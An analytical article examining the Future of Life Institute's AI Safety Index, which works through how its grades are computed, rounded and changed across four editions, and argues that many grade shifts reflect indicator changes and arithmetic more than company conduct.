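# What changes in the FLI AI Safety Index grades show about AI companies

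## The Index, its editions and the grades to be explained

The AI Safety Index grades the companies that build the most capable AI systems on how they handle safety. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, publishes the Index and invites a panel of outside experts to assign the grades. Four editions have appeared since December 2024. Each gives every company a letter grade on the American university scale, from A+ to F, and the numerical score behind it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has come first all four times but has never scored above a C+.

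The Future of Life Institute (FLI) intends the grades to change companies' behaviour. In *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), its two-page summary of the July 2025 edition, it argued that competition can push companies to put profit ahead of safety, and it convenes the panel to improve their incentives. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who is FLI's president, talks of a "race to the top". FLI is also an advocate with a long record of calling for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted alongside the July 2026 grades. The grades are still usable, because FLI's advocacy bears mostly on how strict the standard is, and a strict standard that stays the same does not change any company's grade.

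The Index's purpose does provide a way to test its grades, though. The incentive fails if a company improves on safety and its grade stays the same, and a grade that rises for unrelated reasons rewards the company for something other than safety.

The grades cover six domains:

- Risk Assessment is about the tests that a company actually runs on its current flagship models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, and about whether outsiders get to check them.
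- Current Harms is about results: scores on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), the strength of safeguards, watermarking and user privacy.
- Safety Frameworks covers the published policies in which companies set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.
- Existential Safety concerns preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities.
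- Governance & Accountability takes in a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing is about openness, towards the public and towards governments.

The grading procedure has been broadly the same in every edition. FLI chooses the companies and the indicators, the items on which it gathers evidence, such as bug bounties or watermarking. Its staff collect company documents, press coverage and outside research, and send each company a questionnaire, the company survey, in which it can give unpublished information. FLI compiles all this into grading sheets for the reviewers, who give each company one letter per domain. They do not grade indicators, and they decide for themselves how much each one counts. FLI asks them to grade on an absolute scale rather than rank the companies against one another. On the December 2024 sheet, for example, a C in Risk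 Assessment stood for a serious effort "with notable limitations". Not every reviewer grades every domain. FLI converts the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades into a domain score. It then averages the six domain scores with equal weight and converts the result back into a letter. Anthropic's domain scores in December 2024 ranged from 1.57 to 2.83 and averaged 2.13, which is a C. FLI keeps the individual reviewers' grades confidential.

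### The four editions

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, in 2024. The three later editions are all titled *AI Safety Index*, and FLI distinguishes them by season: "Summer 2025" (July 2025), "Winter 2025" (December 2025) and "Summer 2026" (2026).

| Edition | Published | Evidence cutoff | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
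| December 2024 | 11 December 2024 | 27 November 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 |
| July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 24 June 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 |
| December 2025 | 2 December 2025 | 8 November 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 |
| July 2026 | July 2026 | 3 June 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 |

FLI's sources disagree on two entries. The web page for the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), dates the first edition to November 2024, but the first edition's report is dated December. For July 2025, the two-page summary gives 34 indicators, but the edition's own page gives 33 and lists them all by name, so 34 is probably a slip (the company survey that summer had 34 questions).

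FLI does not count anything a company does after the evidence cutoff, so the December 2025 grades do not reflect Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. FLI calls the Index biannual, but the gaps between the first four cutoffs were about seven, four and a half, and seven months. Companies therefore had much less time to improve for the December 2025 edition than for the second or fourth. On 2 December 2026, FLI's home page still listed the July 2026 edition as a recent project and showed no later edition.

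### The grades

The next table gives every overall score and letter grade FLI has published. The December 2024 figures include FLI's May 2025 corrections.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
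| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) |

Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud are Chinese, Mistral is French, and the other five belong to American groups. Mistral objected to being ranked last, telling Axios that FLI's approach penalises companies that release their models for others to download and adapt. Fair or not, that objection concerns the level of a company's grade and does not explain why the grade should change between editions.

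The grades have changed considerably between editions, often in the same direction. Between December 2024 and July 2025, five of the six companies rose, including OpenAI by 0.78 and Anthropic by 0.51, while Zhipu AI fell by 0.49. In December 2025, six of seven rose. DeepSeek (0.65) and Z.ai (0.50) gained the most, both of which had received failing grades in July. In July 2026, seven of the eight companies fell, all but Meta. The average change among companies graded in both editions was +0.32 in the first interval, +0.24 in the second and −0.16 in the third.

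A common shift, in which many companies' grades move the same way in one edition, suggests a cause that the companies share, such as a new panel or a new set of indicators. But companies can also become less careful about safety at the same time. In July 2026 FLI reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause if their systems came near a danger threshold. That would be a common shift in conduct (what a company does about safety, as distinct from what it discloses and how the panel grades it). Yet these four companies' scores held up best. Three fell by 0.07 or less and Meta's rose, while those of DeepSeek, xAI and Z.ai fell heavily.

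DeepSeek's grades are the hardest to take at face value, because they went from an F to a D and back to an F within twelve months. Either the company adopted a range of safety practices in the second half of 2025 and dropped most of them by the following June, or something other than its practices changed the score. FLI credited it with employees who had become more outspoken about the risks of advanced AI and with a contribution to standard-setting, which seems like weak support for a gain of 0.65.

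### How FLI and the press read a change

FLI has mostly explained the grades by the companies' conduct. It summed up the July 2025 edition as "modest progress by some companies in certain domains". In its newsletter that month, it presented the new grades as a follow-up to those of December 2024 and reported that panel member Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, saw some progress (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

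The press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), explained more specifically that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind partly by becoming more transparent, posting its whistleblower policy and sharing company information for the Index. All three are disclosures, and the last is a disclosure to FLI. They may well deserve credit, because outsiders can hold a company to a policy only once they can read it. But readers who hear that OpenAI overtook a rival on safety will probably picture better tests or stronger safeguards, and might not guess that filling in FLI's questionnaire helped.

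FLI also treated disclosure as conduct throughout the "progress highlights" it published for each company in December 2025. It wrote that Google DeepMind had "improved governance and accountability mechanisms by sharing details about its whistleblower policy", though sharing details of a policy does not improve the policy itself. FLI treated unchanged grades as evidence of conduct too. In the full report, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), it criticized the whole industry because no company had scored above a D in Existential Safety in two consecutive editions.

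*AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's accompanying press release, describes a "clear and growing divide" between the top three companies and the rest. Whether the overall scores show a growing divide depends on the measure. The gap between third and fourth place widened from 0.53 to 0.91. But among the seven companies in both 2025 editions, the top three's average lead over the other four narrowed slightly, from 1.35 points in July to 1.25 in December.

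FLI headlined its July 2026 results "Meta improves and xAI deteriorates", based on their ranks. Meta had climbed from sixth place to fourth, and xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh. Axios repeated the rank changes, as did an agency report that NDTV ran as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Rank is a poor measure in this part of the table, where only 0.19 of a point separated fourth place from eighth in December 2025. Meta would have taken fourth place in July 2026 even if it had scored 1.10 again, because xAI and Z.ai both dropped below that score. Meta's score did rise, by 0.22, and xAI's fell by 0.52, the second-largest loss in the series, so the headline has the direction right for both companies. It doesn't establish whether Meta improved its safety work or only its grade.

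Tegmark told Axios that more than half of the companies had now answered the survey, after hardly any interest at first, and said of their participation, "It shows that they care." Five of eight companies answered in December 2025, and five of nine in July 2026.

### The claim of comparability

All these readings assume that FLI measured the same thing each time. FLI stated this assumption in July 2026, when it wrote that keeping its indicators "largely stable across iterations" lets the Index track how each company's practices change and makes "genuine progress" visible.

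The indicator counts support this claim for the latest edition. FLI carried over 35 indicators from December 2025 and added two. It described the survey as largely consistent with earlier ones and the panel as largely unchanged. The claim is much weaker over the whole series, since the first edition had 42 indicators and the second had 33, which FLI called "an improved set". The new set may have measured safety better in July 2025 but made it harder to tell what had changed since the previous December.

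Even if the indicators stayed the same, a different panel, or the same panel a year later, could grade the same evidence differently, because reviewers weigh the indicators as they see fit. Among the limitations of the July 2026 edition, FLI acknowledges a tension between reviewers' discretion and full consistency, but it discusses consistency only across panelists and domains, not across editions. FLI also acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It is at least as hard to tell whether a grade changed between editions because a company disclosed different information or because its practices changed.

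### What can move a grade

A company's published letter grade can change for at least five reasons. One is rounding. OpenAI went from a C+ to a C in July 2026 when its score fell by 0.03, because the boundary between the two grades is 2.3. Another is a change in the indicators. In July 2026 FLI added two to Current Harms, on major safety incidents and on military use, so a company with a bad record on either could lose points for things it had already been doing.

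The evidence can also change even when the company's practices do not. xAI answered the survey for each of the first three editions but not for the fourth, in which its score nearly halved. The panel's membership has changed from edition to edition, and its members may expect more of a company in 2026 than they did in 2024, even though FLI gives them an absolute grading scale. Finally, the company's conduct can change, which is what most readers take a new grade to mean. These causes can act at the same time and in opposite directions, so a company that did more about safety in the spring of 2026 could still have received a lower score if the reviewers' expectations had risen faster.

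## How reviewers' grades become an overall letter

Rounding is the easiest of these causes to check, because it is arithmetic and FLI publishes most of the numbers. FLI loses some detail each time it averages the grades or converts a score back into a letter. A company's letter grade can drop because its score fell by a few hundredths of a point, and its overall score can stay almost the same while its grade changes in every domain.

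### From letters to an overall score

On the American university scale, an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. Neighbouring grades are therefore 0.3 or 0.4 apart, except at the bottom, where a D- is worth 0.7 more than an F.

Two averages follow:

- Domain score = the sum of the reviewers' grades in the domain ÷ the number of reviewers who graded it
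- Overall score = the sum of the six domain scores ÷ 6

In the December 2024 report, for example, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 2.67 in Risk Assessment, 2.83 in Current Harms, 1.67 in Safety Frameworks, 1.57 in Existential Safety, 2.42 in Governance & Accountability and 1.63 in the domain now called Information Sharing. These add up to 12.79, and dividing by six gives the published overall score of 2.13.

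The same calculation gives the published scores of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but not quite those of the other two companies. Zhipu AI's domain scores average 1.125, and FLI published 1.11. Meta's average 0.667, and FLI published 0.65. FLI rounds domain scores to two decimals, but that can shift their average by no more than 0.005, so rounding doesn't explain either gap. FLI corrected figures from this edition in May 2025 and may have updated one set of numbers without the other, though that is a guess. Neither discrepancy affects a letter grade. For July 2025, averaging the domain scores in the full report, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), gives all seven published overall scores.

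Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it contains. In July 2026 Information Sharing had ten indicators and Existential Safety had four, but a one-point gain in either domain would have added 0.17 to a company's overall score. To gain 0.3 overall, roughly one letter, a company has to gain 1.8 points in a single domain or 0.3 in each of the six.

A company also doesn't have to pass every domain, so one good grade can make up for several bad ones. In December 2024, xAI got an F in four domains but a D- overall. Half of its total came from the transparency and communication domain, where it scored 2.23 and reviewers commended it for supporting SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

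### How much one reviewer counts

The fewer reviewers grade a domain, the more each one affects its score. FLI wrote in December 2024 that at least four reviewers had graded each domain. It gave no such figure for July 2025, but the number appears to have dropped. Every letter grade is worth a whole number of tenths, so the average of two grades is always a multiple of 0.05. With four reviewers, only about half of the averages would be multiples of 0.05, but in July 2025 all 35 domain scores outside Existential Safety were. The Existential Safety scores, such as 0.23 and 0.67, look like averages of three grades. Most likely, three reviewers graded Existential Safety and two graded each of the other five domains.

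If that is right, one reviewer who graded a company one letter higher in one of those five domains would have raised its overall score by 0.025 or 0.033. A reviewer who chose a D- over an F would have raised it by nearly 0.06. With four reviewers per domain, these effects are half as large. The effects are small compared with OpenAI's gain of 0.78 that summer, but several later changes were no bigger. Replacing a reviewer could change a company's score by this much even if the company did nothing new.

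FLI made one adjustment outside this formula in December 2024, when it lowered the transparency grade by one step for companies that had chosen not to engage with the company survey. It told reviewers not to mark these companies down again for the same reason. One grade step in a single domain changes the overall score by 0.05 to 0.07. In later editions, survey participation is an indicator, and reviewers decide how much it counts.

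### From the score back to a letter

Most averages fall between two letters. FLI lists the numerical values as "grade boundaries", but the methodology sections of its July 2025 and July 2026 reports do not explain how it picks the letter for a score in between. The published figures fit rounding down, in which a company receives the highest letter whose value its score has reached:

| Letter | Lowest score | Just under |
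|---|---|---|
| A- | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| B+ | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| B- | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| C+ | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| C- | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| D+ | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| D | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| D- | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| F | 0 | 0.7 |

That the letters are rounded down is an inference, but the evidence for it is strong. Rounding down gives the right letter for all thirty overall scores in the four editions' scorecards, while rounding to the nearest letter would get fifteen of them wrong. Rounding down also fits the 78 domain scores that FLI printed for December 2024 and July 2025. For example, OpenAI got an F in Existential Safety in July 2025 with a score of 0.67, which is very close to a D-.

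Two letters elsewhere in FLI's reports break the rule. DeepSeek's score of 0.85 in Current Harms in July 2025 appears as a D in the summary scorecard and a D- in the table for that domain. OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) appears as a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the paragraph directly above it. Both are probably slips, since in each case the other printed letter is the one the rule predicts.

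Rounding down has mattered most for Anthropic. Its last three scores, 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66, all fall just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-. In December 2025 it missed by 0.03, or a total of 0.18 points across six domains. FLI has emphasized that no company has reached a B-. In July 2026 it wrote that the absence of any grade above a C+ showed that even the strongest companies "remain far from meeting adequate safety expectations". That may well be true, but it would be just as true if Anthropic had scored 2.70 and received a B-.

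### Why OpenAI lost a letter in July 2026

FLI's July 2026 scorecard has a "Grade Trend" row that shows each company's previous letter, with an arrow if the letter has changed. OpenAI has a downward arrow because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, which was enough to lower its letter. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but it has no arrow because 2.01 is still a C. Alibaba Cloud's score fell by 0.11, from 0.98 to 0.87, and it has no arrow either. DeepSeek's score fell by 0.55, and it has the same arrow as OpenAI.

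OpenAI needed another 0.02 to keep its C+. FLI has not said how many reviewers graded each domain in that edition. If only two did, as seems likely for most domains a year earlier, one reviewer could have kept OpenAI at a C+ by grading it one letter higher in one domain. OpenAI's score hardly moved, and it is a better guide to how the company did than the arrow.

### Working out a change from two letters

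The overall score is available for every edition, and FLI also printed domain scores for December 2024 and July 2025. For December 2025, the web page (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition*, 2025) and the two-page summary (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*, 2025) give only letters for the domains. The July 2026 scorecard also gives only letters, and that report's tables for single domains, such as Risk Assessment, no longer include the row of scores they had in July 2025.

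Because scores are rounded down to a letter, we can still set limits on a domain score that FLI has not published. A C means at least 2.0 and less than 2.3, so if a company gets a C in two consecutive editions, its score has changed by less than 0.3. If it goes from a C to a C+, its score could have risen by anything from almost nothing (2.29 to 2.30) to almost 0.7 (2.00 to 2.69). A change of two letters is more informative, because the score must have crossed the whole range of the letter in between. In general, the smallest possible rise is the bottom of the new range minus the top of the old one, and the largest is the top of the new range minus the bottom of the old one.

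The limits are tighter if one of the two scores is known. In July 2025 Anthropic scored 3.7 in Governance & Accountability, an A-. In December it received a B-, so its score had fallen by more than 0.7 and by no more than 1.0. Yet the Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed better governance among Anthropic's progress highlights for December, because the company had shared more about its whistleblower policy. Anyone who relied on the highlights would have wrongly thought that the grade had risen. The improvement and the fall can both be real, since reviewers also weigh other things in this domain and FLI had moved its lobbying indicator to a different domain.

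An F is the least informative grade because it covers every score from 0 to 0.7. Zhipu AI got an F in Safety Frameworks in both of the first two editions, even though its score fell from 0.35 to 0. Readers can see that fall because those two editions have published scores, but they couldn't see a similar one in later editions. Meta has received an F in Existential Safety all four times. In July 2026 reviewers noted as a positive that it had begun to engage with frontier risks. They may have given it a higher score than before, but readers can't tell from the unchanged grade.

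### Changes that cancel out

An overall score can stay put because nothing happened or because the changes offset one another. Between December 2025 and July 2026 Anthropic's score went from 2.67 to 2.66, about as little as a score can move. All six of its domain letters changed:

| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change in the unpublished score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | B | C+ | down by 0.3 to 1.0 |
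| Current Harms | C+ | B- | up by less than 0.7 |
| Safety Frameworks | C+ | B- | up by less than 0.7 |
| Existential Safety | D | D+ | up by less than 0.7 |
| Governance & Accountability | B- | B | up by less than 0.6 |
| Information Sharing | A- | B+ | down by less than 0.7 |

Only the drop in Risk Assessment must have been sizeable. The other five letters moved by a single step, which could have happened with very small changes in score. But the overall score barely moved, so the four rises must have made up for most of what Anthropic lost in Risk Assessment and Information Sharing, adding at least 0.18 in total. Anthropic's steady C+ is therefore poor evidence that the panel's view of the company stayed the same. The panel graded its risk assessment lower and its work in four other areas somewhat higher.

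Google DeepMind's change in the same edition is stranger, because its overall score fell by 0.07 even though its letter grades improved slightly on balance. Information Sharing rose two steps, from a C to a B-, Safety Frameworks fell one step, from a C+ to a C, and the other four letters stayed the same.

Google DeepMind's overall score fell by 0.07, so its six domain scores together lost about 0.42. Information Sharing gained more than 0.4, so the other five domains lost more than 0.8. Safety Frameworks accounts for less than 0.7 of that. The rest must have come from the four domains in which the company's letter did not change, which are Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Existential Safety and Governance & Accountability. Even allowing for the largest possible rounding error in the overall scores, these four lost at least 0.06 in total, and they could have lost much more.

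The July 2026 figures also show that Google DeepMind is close to getting lower letter grades in more domains. The lowest scores consistent with its six domain letters add up to 11.7. Its actual scores add up to about 12.06, so they average 0.06 above their cutoffs. If all six fell by a tenth of a point in the next edition, at least one letter would drop, and a slight decline would look more definite on FLI's scorecard than it was.

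### Rank and grade

FLI often reports results by rank, and a company's rank depends on how the others did. For example, its July 2026 report said that OpenAI "now leads in Risk Assessment", which it credited to a broader set of evaluations and varied external testing. But OpenAI's grade in this domain had fallen from a B to a C+, and it took the lead because Anthropic's grade fell by the same amount. Google DeepMind also had a C+, so the three companies' scores were within 0.4 of one another. FLI did not publish the scores needed to tell how large OpenAI's lead was.

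The fall in Risk Assessment was also large enough to lower OpenAI's overall grade from a C+. Going from a B to a C+ lowers a domain score by more than 0.3, and so the overall score by more than 0.05. If OpenAI had kept its December score in Risk Assessment and received the same grades in the other domains, its overall score would have been about 2.33 or higher, comfortably a C+. FLI thus singled OpenAI out for its lead in a domain where its grade had fallen enough to explain the downward arrow.

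Meta would have reached fourth place that month even if its own score had not risen. The rise was also enough by itself, because Meta's new score of 1.32 was higher than the December scores of both xAI (1.17) and Z.ai (1.12). Meta's domain grades rose in Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks, Governance & Accountability and Information Sharing, but its grade in Current Harms fell two steps, from a D+ to a D-.

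A company can also drop a place in the ranking while its grade improves. OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind in July 2025, even though Google DeepMind's score had risen by 0.21 since December 2024 and its letter grade had risen from D+ to C-.

xAI's seventh place in July 2026 understates the large fall in its score. Its 0.65 would have put it last in December 2025. It avoided last place in 2026 because DeepSeek had fallen even further and FLI had added Mistral, which scored 0.33.

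## Changes in the indicators and domains

A company's score can also change because FLI has changed what it gathers evidence on. FLI has kept six domains since December 2024 and renamed two of them, but it dropped or reworked more than half of its indicators between the first two editions. It has changed the indicators much less since then.

Nearly all of the average gain in July 2025 came from two domains whose indicators FLI had almost completely replaced. In the two later editions, most of the common shift came from domains whose indicators had stayed the same, so it needs another explanation.

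| Domain | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Current Harms | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Safety Frameworks | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Existential Safety | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Governance & Accountability | 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Information Sharing | 5 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |

Some of the changes don't appear in the counts. Current Harms had nine indicators in December 2024 and nine again in July 2026, but only five are the same.

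### From December 2024 to July 2025

The next table matches the two lists by subject, since FLI reworded most of the titles.

| Domain | Kept | Dropped | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | Dangerous-capability evaluations (now two indicators), uplift trials, external testing before release, bug bounties | Researcher access after release, risk assessments before development | Independent review of safety evaluations |
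| Current Harms | AIR-Bench, TrustLLM, fine-tuning protections, watermarking, user privacy | Two jailbreaking leaderboards, carbon offsets, data crawling | HELM Safety, Gray Swan agent challenge, Cisco security test |
| Safety Frameworks | None in the same form | Risk domains, thresholds, model evaluations, decision making, mitigations, conditional pauses, adherence, assurance | Risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, risk governance |
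| Existential Safety | Control strategy, safety research, support for outside research | Capability goals | Internal monitoring and control |
| Governance & Accountability | Company structure, whistleblowing (now three indicators) | Board, leadership, partnerships, internal review, mission statement, compliance with commitments, military use, terms of service | Lobbying (moved from Transparency & Communication) |
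| Information Sharing (earlier Transparency & Communication) | Leaders' statements on extreme risks | Testimony to policymakers, Stanford's transparency index, transparency about safety evaluations | System prompts, behavior specifications, G7 reporting, survey participation, incident reporting |

The Future of Life Institute did not claim in its July 2025 report that this list was stable, but it still compared the two sets of grades in its press release and newsletter.

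Governance & Accountability lost the most indicators. It had ten in December 2024, including one on whistleblowing and others on topics from the board of directors to the terms of service. In July 2025 FLI split whistleblowing into three indicators: whether the policy is public, how good it is, and whether employees feel safe using it. It kept only two others, on company structure and lobbying. FLI removed lobbying from the domain in December 2025, so whistleblowing now makes up three of the four indicators. If reviewers weighed all indicators equally, whistleblowing would have gone from 10% of the governance grade to 75%, and from under 2% of the overall score to 12.5%.

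Reviewers don't seem to weigh the indicators equally, though, so the number of indicators on a subject is a poor guide to how much that subject affects the grade. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company that had published its whistleblowing policy, and it got a C- for governance. Anthropic got an A-, even though FLI was urging it to publish its own policy. Reviewers may have had a low opinion of OpenAI's policy or its record, or they may have cared more about how the companies are set up.

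FLI's description of the Governance & Accountability domain no longer matches its contents either. Since December 2025, FLI has described it as an evaluation of how openly companies share information and of their "public and legislative messaging". None of the four remaining indicators is about legislation, and the description would fit Information Sharing better.

In the Safety Frameworks domain, FLI replaced its eight indicators with a four-part scheme from SaferAI, a research nonprofit that specializes in risk management. Most of the old subjects fit in the new scheme. Adherence, which covered the internal rules meant to make a company follow its framework, is now part of risk governance. But conditional pauses, which are promises to stop development or deployment under certain circumstances, no longer have their own indicator.

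In July 2026, FLI reported that four companies had weakened their pledges to pause. Reviewers sharply criticized this in their comments, yet Anthropic, one of the four, rose from a C+ to a B- in Safety Frameworks. With a separate indicator for pause pledges, the weaker pledge might have had more effect on the grade, or reviewers might still have decided that other parts of the framework outweighed it.

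The Transparency & Communication domain became Information Sharing, and almost all of its subject matter changed. In December 2024, three of its five indicators covered how a company dealt with policymakers and the public through its lobbying, its testimony and its leaders' statements about catastrophic risks. Only the indicator on leaders' statements remained in July 2025. The new indicators covered, among other things, whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model) and whether it reports to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary international scheme.

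The ranking in the domain changed as well. In the December 2024 report, the Future of Life Institute gave its two highest transparency scores to xAI (2.23) and Zhipu AI (2.17). In July 2025, Anthropic led with an A-, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a B each. OpenAI had scored 0.88 in December, so it gained at least 2.12 points, which added at least 0.35 to its overall score, nearly half of its total gain of 0.78. Google DeepMind gained at least 1.87 points, worth at least 0.31 overall, but its overall score rose by only 0.21 because its combined score in the other five domains fell.

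We can do the same calculation for the six companies graded in both editions, using the lowest and highest scores that fit their July letter grades. Information Sharing contributed between 0.17 and 0.22 to their average gain of 0.32, and Safety Frameworks contributed between 0.10 and 0.15. The other four domains together raised or lowered the average by about 0.05 at most.

This doesn't prove that the new indicators caused the gain, because companies had also changed what they did. xAI had drafted a safety framework in the meantime, and OpenAI had shared more about outside tests of its models. But a company that was already publishing its system prompts in 2024 could have gained from the new indicators without doing anything new, and readers can't tell from the overall scores how much of a gain came from new indicators and how much from new practices.

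Risk Assessment kept more of its indicators, and its average score fell by about 0.35 points. The largest drops were Zhipu AI's, from 1.55 to 0.35, and Meta's, from 1.50 to 1.00. Both companies had evidence in their favor under the two indicators that FLI dropped. Zhipu AI had told FLI that it forecast dangerous capabilities before training and gave government officials free access to its models. Meta's downloadable model weights had counted as access for researchers. Losing these indicators may have lowered both companies' scores, but it is unlikely to explain all of Zhipu AI's fall. If all indicators had equal weight, Zhipu AI would have needed to average at least 3.6, better than a B+, on the two dropped indicators for their removal to explain the whole fall, and that seems high for two claims in a questionnaire.

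The most important indicators dropped from Current Harms were two leaderboards on jailbreaking, the use of prompts that get a model past its safeguards. OpenAI had done worst on both. On the leaderboard run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, users had jailbroken OpenAI's model in 4.2% of requests, compared with 1.3% to 1.9% for the models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In July 2025 FLI used two other tests instead, and OpenAI's score in the domain rose from 1.68 to at least 3.0, the largest gain of any company. OpenAI may have gained because its newer models were harder to jailbreak or because the tests changed, but the Index can't show which, because the two editions have no jailbreaking test in common.

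### From July to December 2025

FLI first claimed comparability in its third edition. In the December 2025 report, the Future of Life Institute wrote that stable indicators allow comparison "across iterations" as well as between companies. It had kept 31 of the 33 indicators from July. (The report says 32 out of 34, with the same slip as the July summary.)

The claim holds up fairly well for the average grade. Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety had the same indicators in both editions, and together they accounted for more than half of the average gain of 0.24. Risk Assessment alone accounted for between 0.11 and 0.17. The claim is weaker for individual companies, because FLI changed the other three domains in ways that helped some companies and hurt others.

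Even in Safety Frameworks, where the indicators stayed the same, the grading may have changed. Hardin's press release for July 2025 says the report included safety framework grades from SaferAI's own study. By December, FLI was still using SaferAI's indicators, but its own reviewers did all the scoring. It is unclear whether SaferAI's grades counted toward the July scores or only appeared on the grading sheet. If they counted, comparing the two editions means comparing grades from different graders.

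In the Current Harms domain, FLI dropped the two robustness tests it had introduced in July because it could not repeat them on newer models. It replaced them with benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. These cover jailbreaking, deception, overconfidence and help with bioweapons, and FLI can run them again for each edition. The change should make future editions easier to compare, but it makes this edition harder to compare with July's.

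OpenAI's grade in Current Harms fell from a B to a C-, a drop of more than a full point. Replacing the tests can't account for the whole drop if the indicators had equal weight. Even if OpenAI had earned an A+ on both of the old tests and an F on the new benchmarks, its score would have fallen only to 2.2, still a C. Reviewers had other complaints that winter, and FLI's recommendations to OpenAI included doing more to prevent psychosis and suicide among users.

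FLI also moved lobbying from Transparency & Communication to Governance & Accountability in July, then back in December, as "Policy Engagement", to the first domain, by then renamed Information Sharing. The changes in governance grades closely fit this second move. Once lobbying had left the domain, grades fell for Anthropic and xAI, which reviewers had praised for supporting AI safety rules, and rose for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which reviewers had criticized for lobbying against such rules.

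The move alone could explain OpenAI's higher grade. Removing an F from five equally weighted indicators raises the average by a quarter. OpenAI had a C- for governance in July, and if its score was at least 1.84, that increase would have been enough to raise it to the C+ it received in December.

Moving lobbying out of the governance domain can explain only part of the fall in Anthropic's governance score, from 3.7 to below 3.0, unless reviewers gave lobbying more than half of the weight in July. If the five indicators had equal weight and Anthropic had earned an A+ for lobbying, the other four would have averaged 3.55, so the move would have lowered the score by only 0.15.

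Besides lobbying, FLI added three indicators to Information Sharing, on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. All three are about commitments or endorsements, which is a little odd because one of FLI's criteria for choosing indicators in July was to favor measures companies had demonstrably taken over those they had only promised.

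The Seoul indicator also overlaps with the Safety Frameworks domain. Signatories promised to develop a safety framework, and FLI describes the indicator as a measure of adherence to that pledge. If reviewers take that description literally, a company such as Z.ai, which signed but had not published its framework, can lose points for the same omission under both Information Sharing and Safety Frameworks.

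### Credit for endorsing FLI's own statement

The Superintelligence Statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. According to the December 2025 report, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) issued the Statement, so FLI's index gives companies credit for endorsing FLI's own political demand. FLI discloses this in its methodology section, but the indicator's title, "Endorsement of the Oct. 2025 Superintelligence Statement", doesn't mention FLI.

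FLI lists the Statement, the EU Code and the Seoul commitments as three "key global voluntary commitments". This gives an advocacy group's demand the same status as a code tied to EU law and pledges from an intergovernmental summit. The Statement also doesn't belong in a domain about sharing information, since a company can endorse a ban without disclosing anything about its models or safety work.

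One argument for including the indicator is that if nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence, a company's willingness to wait matters for safety, perhaps more than its bug bounty. But reasonable people disagree about the ban, and those who oppose it will see the indicator as a test of political agreement. FLI could have avoided the conflict of interest by asking more generally under what conditions a company would stop, roughly as its old indicator on conditional pauses did.

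However, the indicator can't have much effect on the grades. With equal weights, it makes up a tenth of one domain, so moving from an F to an A+ on it would raise the overall score by 0.07. Survey participation, another of the ten indicators, also concerns a company's dealings with FLI. Together, the two could change the overall score by up to 0.14.

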